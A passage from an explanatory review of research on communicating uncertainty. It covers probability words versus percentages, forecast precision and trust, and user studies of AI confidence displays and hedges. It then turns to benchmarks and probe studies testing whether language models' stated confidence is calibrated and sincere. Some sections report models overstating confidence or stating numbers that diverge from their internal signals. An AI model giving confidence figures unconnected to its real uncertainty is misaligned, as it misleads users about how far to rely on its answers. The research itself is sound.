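Switching from percentages to frequencies therefore doesn't always improve understanding. Frequencies may help with very small chances, since some people find 1 in 1,000 easier to understand than 0.1%. When people have to compare several chances, a single number such as a percentage works better. Frequencies should all be out of the same total, and 100 is easier to understand and remember than 10,000. Giving both a frequency and a percentage seems to add nothing.

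Another option is an icon array, a grid of, say, 100 small figures with some coloured in to show how many people are affected. Bonner and colleagues recommend simple visual displays like this for less numerate readers. A chance seems larger when the picture shows only the affected people than when it shows everyone. Adding a full grid to a number such as "4 in 100" doesn't change how likely the event seems, but it might still help people understand the number.

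Adding more pictures doesn't always help readers. In one study that Ancker and colleagues review, a second icon array showing the average person's risk didn't help people tell different risks apart, and may have made this harder for less numerate people. In another, adding the chances of other comparable events helped less numerate readers tell risks apart but made no difference for other readers.

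One compromise is to give both a number and a word, as in "80%, so fairly likely". Adding a number to a word clearly helps readers, as in the experiment with ranges in brackets, but the benefit of adding a word to a number is much less certain. Bonner and colleagues warn that the combination can lead people to overestimate a risk, and Ancker and colleagues found only three usable findings, which were inconsistent.

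Words may be more useful for explaining what a number means in practice. In one study, people saw scores for quality of care, some with labels such as "poor" or "excellent". The labels led less numerate people to use the scores more and rely less on their mood. However, labels can also influence people too much. Calling a test result "abnormal" changed how people saw their risk, and what they intended to do about it, more than the number alone did.

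### Is "80%" falsely precise?

Many experts object that a number such as 80% suggests more knowledge than anyone has. A standard textbook on intelligence work raises the question of what, apart from stronger conviction, separates a 7-in-10 chance from a 6-in-10 chance. The objection is both that forecasters can't make such fine distinctions and that readers will take the numbers too seriously.

Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018), in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, tested the claim about forecasters. They used 888,328 forecasts that 1,832 volunteers made between 2011 and 2015 in a tournament funded by the US intelligence services. The volunteers gave percentage answers to 380 yes-or-no questions, such as whether North Korea would test a nuclear bomb before a certain date.

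The researchers then made the forecasts vaguer to see whether they became less accurate. They sorted the percentages into ranges like those that official phrases stand for, and replaced each percentage with the midpoint of its range. For example, the US lexicon defines "likely" as 55–80%, so forecasts of 60% and 75% both became 67.5%. If the difference between 60% and 75% had carried no information, this rounding would not have worsened the Brier score (where lower is better).

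The table shows how much the average Brier score worsened. The three-category version represents low, moderate and high confidence. The two-category version represents phrases such as "we judge", which convey only that something is more likely than not.

| Forecasters | Seven official phrases | Seven equal categories | Three categories | Two categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 0.7% | 1.9% | 11.8% | 31.4% |
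| Untrained, working alone | 0.5% | 0.5% | 5.9% | 15.0% |
| Trained, working in groups | 0.8% | 3.3% | 17.8% | 48.6% |
| Superforecasters (top 2% each year) | 6.1% | 40.4% | 236.1% | 562.0% |

Vagueness made every group less accurate, especially the best forecasters. On the median question, using two categories made the superforecasters' scores 142% worse. Such large percentages partly reflect how good their scores were to begin with. If someone gives 95% to an event that happens, the squared error is 0.0025. Rounding the forecast to 83.3%, the midpoint of the top third of the scale, raises the error to 0.028, about eleven times as much but still small.

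These results are strong evidence against using "we judge" but only weak evidence against a good lexicon, since the average forecaster lost less than 1% in accuracy when limited to the seven official phrases. But the calculation assumes that readers know the lexicon and take "likely" to mean exactly 67.5%. Lay readers disagree widely about what such words mean, so they would probably lose more accuracy.

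More precise numbers weren't always better. When forecasters other than the superforecasters gave probabilities close to 0 or 100%, rounding these to the midpoint of the outermost of seven equal categories slightly improved the score on the median question. This suggests that ordinary forecasters are often overconfident when they say "98%". The volunteers seldom tried to be very exact, and about three-quarters of their forecasts were multiples of five.

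Numeracy and education didn't predict who could make useful fine distinctions once the researchers took overall accuracy into account. An hour of training in probability did, and so did working in a team. However, the volunteers weren't typical of the public. Nearly two-thirds had a degree, and the analysis included only people who had made at least 25 forecasts in a year. The study also tested how well people produce probabilities, not how well they read them. An assistant would have to pass the same kind of test, because the difference between its 70% and its 80% only means something if the answers it rates at 80% are right more often.

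*Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser, 2017) reports survey experiments with national security professionals. Participants who received numerical estimates were less willing to support risky actions and more open to gathering further information than those who received verbal estimates. One would expect the opposite if the numbers had created an illusion of certainty.

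The same experiments partly supported the critics. When the professionals made the estimates themselves, giving numbers made them more overconfident, especially those who were worst at the task. The result for readers is more relevant here because people using an assistant read estimates rather than make them, though the readers in these experiments assess risks for a living and most users don't.

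Extra decimal places don't always help readers. Both parts of the Making Numbers Meaningful review include a study of an online cancer risk calculator in which people trusted percentages most when they had no more than one decimal place and remembered whole numbers best. Those two findings alone make "80%" easier to defend than "80.37%".

### Does admitting uncertainty cost trust?

An assistant's maker might still prefer to leave the number out, for fear that showing uncertainty will reduce users' trust. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles et al., 2020) reports five large studies that tested a similar fear about official statistics and news. People read facts and figures with or without a statement of uncertainty, which was sometimes a numerical range and sometimes a sentence saying that the true figure could be higher or lower.

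People noticed the uncertainty whether it was expressed as a numerical range or an explicit verbal statement. Trust in the figures fell slightly overall, mainly because of the verbal statements, and there was little sign that numerical ranges reduced it. Small hedges such as "about" or "estimated" didn't reduce trust, but people didn't recognize them as signs of uncertainty. A reply such as "it's about 31 January" might therefore preserve trust in an assistant without alerting users that the date is uncertain.

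This comparison was valuable because Ancker and colleagues had found no usable health studies comparing how words and numbers affect trust. Other research on numerical ranges is less reassuring. *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (2023) describes a study in which people who saw predicted COVID-19 deaths as a range trusted scientists less than people who saw a single number.

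People also differ in how they react to ranges. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* (2019) reports that, across several studies of environmental health risks, 25–49% of participants took a range as a sign of honesty and competence, while 8–20% took it as a sign of dishonesty or incompetence. In small focus groups about breast cancer screening, a graph with a range around the estimate confused women in the less-educated groups and made them trust the information less. Women in the more-educated groups accepted the range more readily and generally wanted patients to see it.

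A range around a death toll describes how well scientists have measured it, while "I'm 80% sure" describes how far to rely on the speaker. Some loss of trust may be the right response to such a percentage, since a user who trusts an answer given at 60% as much as one given at 95% has ignored what the assistant said.

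## What do users do when an AI assistant shows its confidence?

The research on weather forecasts and health risks suggests how people might react to "80% sure", but little of it involved AI. Experiments with AI systems test this more directly, though they measure different things. Some measure felt trust, which is how much people say they trust a system, usually on a rating scale. Others measure reliance, which is whether people follow the system's answer, or decision accuracy, which is whether their final answer is right. A user could rate an assistant as untrustworthy and still file a tax return by the date it gave. Reliance is appropriate when people follow right answers and reject wrong ones, so less reliance isn't always better.

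### What people take "confidence" to mean

Warren and colleagues interviewed eight Americans aged 16 to 29, all regular users of AI tools, and showed them mock-ups of a chatbot answering questions about a drug's side effects. All eight wanted to know how confident the chatbot was, but they disagreed about what a percentage meant. It could be the chance that the answer was right, the share of the answer that was right, or the share that came from the cited source. Several switched between interpretations during a single interview. One thought high confidence meant the chatbot had already checked: "you double-checked, you verified. So I wouldn't need to do that."

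The "already verified" reading is probably the most dangerous. Someone who takes "85% confident" to mean that the chatbot has checked the answer has less reason to check it themselves than someone who takes it to mean a 15% chance of error.

Most interviewees preferred percentages to labels such as "high confidence" because percentages seemed more exact. A few objected that a percentage is vague too if nobody explains how the system arrived at it. Many also wanted to see sources, and used the confidence figure to judge how much research to do themselves.

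Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, asked 186 people why they thought an AI search engine they had just used had hedged some of its answers. Just over half (102) thought it had trouble with the question, for instance because it had found conflicting information. A few thought it was trying to seem more human, protect its credibility or avoid liability. A user who thinks a hedge is there only to avoid liability has little reason to act on it.

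Warren and colleagues also surveyed 1,000 US adults who used AI at least once a month. Of these, 79% rated it important to know that a chatbot wasn't confident when the question was about health, and 59% did for everyday questions such as recipes. Yet asking the chatbot for its confidence was one of the least common ways of checking an answer. People more often searched online or looked at the chatbot's sources. Only 14 of the 1,000 said they always checked.

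### One answer, rated once

The largest experiment on confidence displays found small effects. Warren and colleagues showed 5,151 US adults one screenshot each, in which a chatbot answered a question about caring for a snake plant, a physics problem or the dose of a blood pressure drug. Some of the answers were right and others wrong. A control group saw the answer alone. The other groups saw one of these additions:

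- a label marking the answer as high or low confidence;
- the same information in a more prominent speech bubble;
- a percentage, either 85% or 30%;
- icons showing sources;
- source icons with a sentence such as "Plant experts agree on this approach".

Participants rated the answer's accuracy and their trust in the chatbot from 1 to 5. They then learned whether the answer was right and rated their trust again.

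People rated the accuracy of high-confidence answers at 3.77 on average and low-confidence answers at 3.62. With thousands of participants, even a gap this small is statistically clear, but it would hardly matter to a designer. People rated even the low-confidence answers above the midpoint of the scale, although an answer marked 30% is, taken literally, more likely to be wrong than right. They also barely distinguished right answers, which averaged 3.78, from wrong ones, which averaged 3.63.

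Users initially trusted the chatbot slightly less when it showed percentages than when it showed high/low labels, by about 0.13 standard deviations. Yet most of the interviewees liked percentages, which shows that people may like a display without trusting the chatbot more because of it.

Once participants knew whether the answer was right, the differences between displays disappeared. Trust was then 1.9 standard deviations higher for right answers than for wrong ones. Trust still fell more after high-confidence answers (0.57 points on average) than after low-confidence ones (0.41), probably in part because the high-confidence answers had higher ratings to begin with.

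Warren and colleagues suggest that assistants should lean towards showing low confidence, because confident errors reduce trust more than hedged right answers do. That comparison only weakly supports the advice. Trust rises when an answer proves right and falls when it proves wrong, so a wrong answer would have left users with less trust than a right one, whatever confidence the assistant showed.

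### Twenty puzzles and a second chance

Confidence labels seem to matter more when people have to choose an answer. Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026), in *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, gave 184 adults 20 difficult five-option logic puzzles. Participants first answered alone, then saw a suggestion from a simulated AI and could change their answer. Each suggestion came with a phrase describing the system as highly, moderately or slightly confident. Half of the suggestions were right.

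On eight puzzles, the confidence label was high for a right suggestion or low for a wrong one. Participants' accuracy on these puzzles rose by 20 percentage points after they saw the suggestion. On seven other puzzles, the label was misleading, and accuracy rose by only 2 points. Participants tended to accept wrong suggestions labelled high confidence and to reject right ones labelled low confidence. The study's index of rejecting right suggestions was 0.53 for high-confidence labels and 5.96 for low-confidence ones.

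The helpful labels that Fregosi and colleagues call "calibrated" are always high for right answers and low for wrong ones, which is perfect discrimination rather than calibration in the usual sense. Even a perfectly calibrated assistant gives some wrong answers at 80%, and Fregosi and colleagues would count each of those as miscalibrated. No real assistant discriminates perfectly, so the 20-point gain is closer to an upper limit than to a forecast of what calibration would achieve.

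The experiment also can't separate the benefit of the labels from the benefit of the suggestions, because every participant saw labels. The helpful and misleading labels appeared on different puzzles, always in the same order, so some of the difference may come from the puzzles.

Even so, the contrast with the screenshot experiment is large, and the designs explain much of it. Warren and colleagues' participants judged one answer once and had nothing to decide, while Fregosi and colleagues' participants chose twenty times whether to keep or change their own answer, and the label helped them choose. Money probably wasn't the reason, because the researchers describe no payment for right answers and no feedback. Having to commit to an answer seems to be what matters.

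The two experiments also measured different outcomes. A label that changes an average rating by only a fraction of a point can still change a close decision. Neither experiment shows how percentages affect decisions, because Fregosi and colleagues expressed confidence only in words. They chose words partly because one earlier study had treated 75% as high confidence and another had treated it as medium.

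### Longer answers seem surer

When an assistant doesn't show its confidence, people infer it from the prose. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) tested how well they do this. In the study, 301 people in the US each read 40 answers with the model's explanations and estimated the chance that each answer was right. The answers to multiple-choice exam questions came from GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2, and the answers to trivia questions came from a version of GPT-4o. Newer models have since replaced all three.

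Readers who saw the models' ordinary explanations could barely tell right answers from wrong ones. Their estimates had AUROCs of 0.59 to 0.60, where 0.5 is chance. Confidence scores computed from the models' token probabilities reached 0.75 to 0.78 on the same questions. The token probabilities therefore contained information about which answers were doubtful that readers didn't get from the explanations. On the exam questions, readers also generally overestimated the models' accuracy.

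In a second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues varied the wording and length of the explanations. Each response began with a phrase such as "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", and gave a long explanation, a short one or none. For GPT-3.5, the long explanations had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34, while responses without an explanation had about 9 words.

Readers were more confident when the wording was more confident, but also when the explanation was longer. The extra text didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones; the average AUROC was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for bare statements. So a user who gets "31 January" with three paragraphs about filing rules may feel surer of the date than one who gets the date alone. A long explanation after "I'm not sure" can also undo some of the warning.

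The researchers then checked what would happen if the wording matched the model's token probabilities by keeping only readers' estimates from cases where the two happened to agree, such as "I am not sure" on an answer with low probability. In these cases, the estimates were better calibrated and better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

Better estimates didn't lead to better decisions, though. Participants also had to answer the multiple-choice questions themselves, and matching the wording to the model's confidence didn't make their answers more accurate. They chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those same questions. They could see that an answer was doubtful but didn't know enough to pick a better one.

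### Hedges when people can look things up

In September 2023, Kim and colleagues ran an experiment with 404 people in the US. Participants answered eight hard yes-or-no medical questions and could use any source they liked, just as users outside an experiment can usually look up an answer they doubt. One group had no AI. The others saw answers from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing, which the researchers had selected so that four were right and four were wrong. For two of these groups, half of the answers began with a hedge, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but…") or in a general form ("It's not clear, but…").

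| What participants saw | Willingness to use the system (1–5) | Agreed with the AI | Final answers right |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 58.4% | 74.2% |
| AI answers without hedges | 3.25 | 80.9% | 63.9% |
| First-person hedge on half | 2.91 | 74.8% | 72.8% |
| General hedge on half | 3.36 | 77.6% | 67.9% |

(The agreement figure for people without AI shows how often they reached the same answer by themselves.)

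First-person hedges, such as "I'm not sure", reduced agreement by 6 points and raised accuracy by 9. General hedges, such as "it's not clear", also reduced agreement and raised accuracy, but the changes were too small to rule out chance. This may be because participants more often read the first-person wording as a limitation of the system and the general wording as a sign that the question was hard or the information conflicting.

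First-person hedges reduced one measure of felt trust, people's willingness to use the system, but hardly changed the other, their beliefs about its competence and honesty (3.86, compared with 3.90 without hedges). A company that tracks only willingness to use its assistant would see these hedges as a failure, even though they helped people get more answers right.

The hedges helped even though Kim and colleagues placed them at random, so a hedge was as likely to appear on a right answer as on a wrong one. The hedges seem mainly to have made people more careful. In the first-person group, participants said they had done their own internet search for 34% of hedged answers and 23% of unhedged ones.

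Hedging answers at random can make users more accurate when half the assistant's answers are wrong, but it would help less with a better assistant. In an exploratory analysis of the first-person group, hedging a wrong answer raised participants' accuracy from 43.6% to 52.0%, while hedging a right one lowered it from 92.2% to 89.2%. If those effects stayed the same, random hedges would do more harm than good once the assistant was right more than about 74% of the time. The estimates are too rough to give an exact threshold, but the more accurate an assistant is, the more important it is that it hedges the answers that are actually doubtful.

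Hedges also didn't eliminate the harm caused by wrong answers. On the questions the AI got wrong, people without AI were right 64.7% of the time, while people who saw unhedged answers were right 33.0% of the time. People who saw first-person hedges still scored well below the group without AI.

### Scores for words, steps and whole answers

A single percentage can't show which part of a long answer is doubtful, so researchers have tried more detailed displays. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) compared such displays in a study of 192 US graduates who didn't work in medicine. Participants answered eight hard medical questions with help from GPT-4o mini, which was wrong on half of them. They could follow links in the answer or use a search panel beside it. One group saw no uncertainty information, a second saw one score for the whole answer, a third saw a diagram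 with a score for each reasoning step, and a fourth saw words with low token probabilities shaded red.

The shading raised agreement with the AI from 67.4% to 73.0%, while the other displays made no reliable difference. Shading may raise agreement because a few red words make the unshaded text around them look trustworthy. Token probabilities are a poor basis for that impression, because a model can split probability between "often" and "usually" when the fact is not in doubt, or assign a high probability to a wrong date.

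The diagram of reasoning steps made people check less. They clicked a link for 31.8% of questions, compared with 55.7% in the group without uncertainty information, and searched for 24.7%, compared with 34.2%. They were also less confident in their own answers (3.96 out of 5, compared with 4.25), so greater confidence doesn't explain why they checked less.

Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the diagram let people judge the answer's reliability without consulting outside sources. That would save effort if the scores were good, but the researchers deliberately used scores typical of current methods, which are often too confident about wrong answers. The diagram may instead have made people think the answer had already been checked, as a percentage can.

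None of the displays improved decisions. Final answers were right 65.7% of the time without uncertainty information and between 61.7% and 64.8% with it, differences that could easily be due to chance. People's confidence in the AI's answers didn't differ reliably between groups either, so asking people how much they trusted the AI would not have revealed the change in checking.

The three displays differed in appearance and in the source of their numbers, as well as in detail. The shading used token probabilities, while the other two used numbers the model had stated. The experiment can't separate the effects of these differences, but it does show that expressing doubt doesn't always send people to other sources. A short phrase like "I'm not sure, but…" gives readers little except a reason to look elsewhere, whereas a detailed diagram gives them something to study instead.

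### Do people learn to discount a badly calibrated assistant?

Many assistants overstate their confidence, which might matter less if users learned to correct for it. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) tested whether 200 people would learn to do so. In each of 50 rounds, participants watched coloured dots for a second and saw an AI's judgement of which colour had more dots, along with its confidence as a percentage from 0 to 100. They then guessed whether the AI was right and immediately found out. The colours were equally common, so the confidence figure was the only useful clue.

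The AI was right half the time in every group, but its confidence followed a different pattern in each. In the overconfident version, for example, an answer was more likely wrong than right unless the AI's stated confidence was above 75%. In the reversed version, high confidence meant the AI was probably wrong.

| Pattern of AI confidence | Correct guesses, rounds 1–10 | Correct guesses, rounds 41–50 |
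|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62% | 86% |
| Overconfident | 55% | 87% |
| Underconfident | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | 42% | 69% |

People learned to correct for overconfidence and ended up doing as well as the standard group. Reversed confidence was much harder to learn. The researchers counted people as having learned if at least 60% of their guesses late in the session were correct, and 44% of the reversed group fell short, compared with under 15% in the other groups. Li and Steyvers fitted a model of how people updated their beliefs, and it suggests that people started out expecting higher confidence to mean higher accuracy. Those who failed to learn ended up largely ignoring the number.

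Calibration still matters, because users can't always adjust for poor confidence scores. The scores in this study separated right from wrong answers far better than most real ones do, and an ideal observer using them could have correctly judged 97% of answers as right or wrong. A user can learn to treat "90%" as "60%", but experience won't help if right and wrong answers both come with 90%. The AI's confidence also followed one pattern throughout, while a real assistant may be overconfident about tax and underconfident about cooking.

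Earlier work suggests that people can make some of these distinctions. According to *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (2023), users whose AI was miscalibrated on one type of input lost trust in it for that type. Five confidently wrong predictions were enough to reduce trust, and the loss persisted over later interactions. In *Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence on User Trust* (2024), most participants who had help judging the AI's calibration noticed when its confidence was too high or too low. They also trusted it less than people without that help did.

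Learning seems to depend heavily on finding out the right answers. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested this without any confidence display. Their participants discussed reasoning questions with a language model instructed to argue for a particular answer. For the first four questions, the model argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. The researchers then measured how often it persuaded people on a fifth question.

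When people learned the right answer after each conversation, helpful models persuaded them 67% of the time and unhelpful ones 21%. Without this feedback, the figures were 38% for helpful models and 48% for unhelpful ones, so people hadn't learned to prefer the helpful models. Feedback didn't always stop people from following an unhelpful model. In the first experiment, with 123 students, the last question was one they had felt unsure about. Of the students with an unhelpful model, 61% still agreed with it on that question after it had been wrong four times in a row.

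The evidence is thinnest for people who ask an assistant their own questions over weeks or months, as most users do. Neither Li and Steyvers nor Jones and colleagues followed such users. Li and Steyvers' participants got feedback within seconds, in a session of about nine minutes, and had no knowledge of their own to draw on. Jones and colleagues studied longer conversations, but their participants could judge the model's reliability only from its track record. Someone who asks an assistant about a tax deadline may learn that the answer was wrong only when a penalty notice arrives, and by then they may not remember whether the assistant had said "80% sure".

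## Are the percentages that models state accurate and sincere?

Users seldom get feedback quickly enough to correct for a badly calibrated assistant, so they depend heavily on its numbers being good to begin with. Stated percentages are inaccurate if they are badly calibrated, and insincere if they have little to do with the model's own uncertainty. Accuracy is easier to test because it only requires questions with known answers.

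### How 15 models did on Confidence Bench

ffrench-Constant and colleagues wrote the 200 questions in Confidence Bench to draw out different kinds of mistake. There are 50 of each type:

- spatial puzzles, such as where a marble ends up if someone puts it in a mug with a hole in the bottom and turns the mug over;
- calculations with several steps, where one slip gives a plausible wrong answer;
- the exact wording of well-known books, such as the fifth word of a chapter in a Harry Potter novel;
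- facts the model has almost no way of knowing, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on 1 April 2026.

The researchers asked each model for a letter and a whole number from 0 to 100, and explained that 100 meant certainty, 50 a coin flip and 25 a random guess among the four options. Each model answered the whole set three times. When a model refused, or replied in a form the researchers couldn't read, they picked an answer at random and scored it at 25% confidence. Leaving refusals out would have made models that refuse the hardest questions look better. But most refusals concerned the wording of books, and most of those were about copyright, so a model that refused for legal reasons was scored like one that guessed and reported 25% confidence.

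The table shows seven of the models and a human volunteer. The last column shows the score calculated for each if it had given every answer the same confidence, equal to its overall accuracy. Confidence figures that vary from answer to answer are useful only if they score better than this.

| | Right answers | ECE | Brier score | Brier score at constant confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.069 | 0.103 | 0.182 |
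| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.086 | 0.103 | 0.143 |
| Human volunteer | 70.5% | 0.053 | 0.105 | 0.208 |
| GPT-5 Standard | 76.6% | 0.067 | 0.117 | 0.179 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.5% | 0.141 | 0.149 | 0.190 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 0.198 | 0.213 | 0.212 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 57.8% | 0.169 | 0.251 | 0.244 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.344 | 0.367 | 0.247 |

Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro have the same Brier score. Gemini answered more questions correctly, but Claude's confidence better separated its right answers from its wrong ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 would have scored about as well if they had stated their average accuracy as their confidence in all 200 answers, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite would have scored much better. Flash-Lite gave nearly all its answers with either about 25% or 80–100% confidence, and its high-confidence answers were often wrong.

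Larger models did better than smaller ones of the same generation, but newer models weren't always better than older ones. Flash-Lite, one of the newest Google models in the test, came last. The human volunteer, who had internet access and one minute per question, did about as well as the best models, but one person's result can't show how people in general would score.

On the unknowable questions, the better models tended to give 25% as their confidence, although more than 25% of their guesses were right. This underconfidence does little harm, and the prompt may have encouraged it by specifying which number to use for a guess.

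### What developers report about newer models

Developers' safety reports on later models give limited information about calibration. The honesty section of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 uses AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge across 41 topics without web search. The test grades each answer as correct, incorrect or an abstention, and the score is the share of correct answers minus the share of incorrect ones. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.57, slightly below its predecessor, Mythos 5. It abstained less often, so it gave more correct answers and more incorrect ones.

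Very different models can get the same net score. A model that answers everything and is right 78.5% of the time scores 0.57, and so does one that gets 60% right and 3% wrong and declines to answer the rest. A user would have much more reason to double-check the first model's answers. The score also doesn't measure how sure the model sounded when it answered.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) measures hallucinations (false statements presented as fact) using past conversations in which ChatGPT users had flagged an error. It counts how often Astra makes any factual error and how often it repeats the flagged one. Astra made substantially fewer errors than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but neither company's section on hallucinations shows whether answers given with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time.

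### Easy questions, hard questions and long answers

Independent tests suggest that a model's numbers can be very good on easy questions. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) gave DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 100 trivia questions and asked for an answer and a confidence figure in the same reply. DeepSeek was right 90.9% of the time and Sonnet 91.9%. Their ECEs were 0.029 and 0.048. Their AUROCs were 0.956 and 0.937, so wrong answers nearly always came with lower confidence than right ones. DeepSeek made only nine mistakes and Sonnet eight, so these figures are rough.

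The results also depended on correcting marking errors. Automatic marking put the models' accuracy at 86% and 88%, which was too low because it rejected correct answers such as "Hazell" for "James Hazell". The answer key also wrongly listed ten Grand Slam titles for the tennis player Jimmy Connors, when the model had correctly answered eight. When a confident, correct answer is marked wrong, the model appears overconfident. Meyer and colleagues rechecked only the answers marked wrong, so they would have missed any wrong answers that the automatic marking had accepted.

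Calibration can be much worse on hard factual questions. In *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026), a version of the open model Qwen had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.661 on SimpleQA, the question set with the lowest accuracy in the study. The model was overconfident, stating confidence about 66 percentage points too high on average. We would expect a high ECE like this if questions get harder and stated confidence doesn't fall to match. For example, a model that always states 95% confidence looks well calibrated on trivia it gets right 92% of the time, but very overconfident on questions it gets right 20% of the time.

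Training a model to forecast doesn't guarantee accurate confidence either. Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, tested Eternis-Forecaster 8B, a small model that its developer had trained to predict real-world events. They ran each of 296 questions ten times at each of ten settings for how randomly the model chose its words. It was overconfident across the range. The usual training for such models rewards only right answers, so it penalizes a confident mistake no more than a cautious one.

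Long answers contain many claims, and one percentage can't cover them all. Meyer and colleagues had DeepSeek write five claims about each of 20 people, with a confidence figure for each claim. Claude Sonnet 5 then compared the claims with Wikipedia without seeing the confidence figures. It marked 20 claims as contradicted, but the researchers overturned 15 of those after checking them by hand. The final count was 83 claims that Wikipedia supported, five that it contradicted and 12 that it didn't settle.

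Average confidence was 91.9% for the supported claims and 83.0% for the contradicted ones. Only five claims were contradicted, so the size of that gap could easily change in a larger study. Overall, the percentages weren't badly calibrated, since confidence averaged about 91% across the 88 settled claims and 94% of those claims were right. But 83% still looks reassuring to a reader, and one of the false claims had a confidence of at least 90%.

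### Asking for confidence in another way

A model's stated confidence in the same answer can change with the wording of the question. Meyer and colleagues showed each model its own trivia answers and asked for the probability that they were right. They then asked again in different words, and once more for the probability that the answers were wrong, which they subtracted from 100%. The number moved by 4 to 8 percentage points on average. For 4% to 9% of answers, the new wording moved the number across an 80% threshold, so an app that hid answers below 80% would have shown them under one wording and hidden them under the other.

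The results also depended on when the models were asked for their confidence. DeepSeek's ECE was 0.029 when it gave its confidence along with the answer and 0.133 when it rated the answer in a separate step, where its stated confidence was too low. For Sonnet, the separate step made calibration worse but discrimination slightly better. Some of Sonnet's variation may be due to chance, because the researchers couldn't turn off the randomness in its replies.

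Kim and Kang tested how models rate answers that somebody else supplies. They used five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model), which is small by current standards. When a right answer had two accepted spellings, confidence was 11 points higher for the one that the dataset used as its main form. Confidence in a right answer and in a plausible wrong one differed by under 6 points on average, and the right answer got the higher number in only about a third of pairs. A user who pastes in a friend's answer and asks "how sure are you that this is right?" may therefore get a number that depends partly on how the friend wrote it.

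These results make it hard to call a model well calibrated without specifying the prompt. The Confidence Bench prompt defined what 25, 50 and 100 meant, but a person asking about a tax deadline usually doesn't request a number. A model that gives well-calibrated percentages on request may still sound certain in ordinary chat.

Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, tested three open models. Like Liu and colleagues, they compared how decisive each reply sounded with how well it agreed with other replies, but they used a scale where 1 means a perfect match and 0.5 means no relation. The models scored 0.52 or 0.53 with a prompt that encouraged short answers, and only 0.55 to 0.59 when asked to express their uncertainty.

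### Comparing the number with other signs of uncertainty

To check whether a model's stated confidence is sincere, researchers can compare it with signs of uncertainty that don't depend on what the model says about itself, such as token probabilities, agreement among repeated answers, and the model's internal activity. Asking the model whether it meant what it said doesn't help much, because its reply would be another statement to check.

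Token probabilities are the quickest to obtain, but they are sensitive to the preceding text, which complicates comparisons. Kim and Kang compared stated confidence with token probabilities for their five models on four sets of questions, giving 20 combinations. When only the bare question came before the answer, stated confidence was better at separating right answers from wrong ones, with an average AUROC of 0.70 against 0.57 for token probabilities. When they put the original prompt before the same answers, the AUROC for token probabilities rose to 0.76, higher than for stated confidence. Most of the change came from the instructions in the prompt. Whether a study finds stated confidence better or worse than token probabilities can therefore depend on what text comes before the answer, a detail that many readers would skip.

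Agreement between repeated answers is easier to understand, but it doesn't reveal mistakes that a model makes every time. Meyer and colleagues asked each trivia question three more times and counted how many replies matched the original answer. This count separated right from wrong answers less well than stated confidence did (AUROCs of 0.77 and 0.79). All three extra replies matched the original in four of DeepSeek's nine mistakes and two of Sonnet's eight. However, three repeats give only a coarse measure of agreement.

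### Reading confidence from internal activity

To examine a language model's internal activity, researchers train a small statistical model called a probe. They run the language model on many questions with known answers and record its activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. They then fit the probe, often just a weighted sum of those numbers, to predict whether each answer is right. If the probe also works on new questions, the activations must contain some information about correctness.

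Probes often outperform stated confidence. In *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, a probe did better on every measure and stayed calibrated on a new set of factual questions, where the expected calibration error (ECE) of stated confidence more than doubled. Sarfati and colleagues found the same advantage in forecasting. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026), a probe could detect when a model was working from corrupted information, while the model's stated confidence worked more like a yes-or-no check on whether the final answer looked plausible.

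The probe has an advantage over the stated numbers because it learned from a large set of marked answers. Anyone with those marks could also correct the stated numbers, for instance by reading "95%" as 60%. Such a correction would improve calibration but not discrimination, which AUROC measures. The probe's higher AUROC in *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* is therefore better evidence than any gain in calibration that the stated number omits information in the model about whether its answer is right.

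Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, investigated why the confidence a model states differs from how often it is right. They studied Llama, Qwen and Mistral models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, running each question 50 times to measure how often the model got it right. They trained one probe to predict that share and another to predict the confidence the model would state. In one Qwen model, the accuracy probe's predictions had a correlation of 0.80 with how often the model was right.

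Each probe's weights define a direction among the model's activations. Miao and Ungar compared the two directions and found a cosine similarity below 0.04, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means at right angles. The activity that predicts the model's stated confidence therefore seems largely separate from the activity that predicts its success. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because two probes with thousands of weights can look unrelated and still make similar predictions. Miao and Ungar acknowledge this problem and report further analyses that they say support their conclusion.

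This probe also can't distinguish a right answer from a wrong one to the same question, because it reads the activations before the model starts to answer. At that point, it can estimate how hard the question is for the model.

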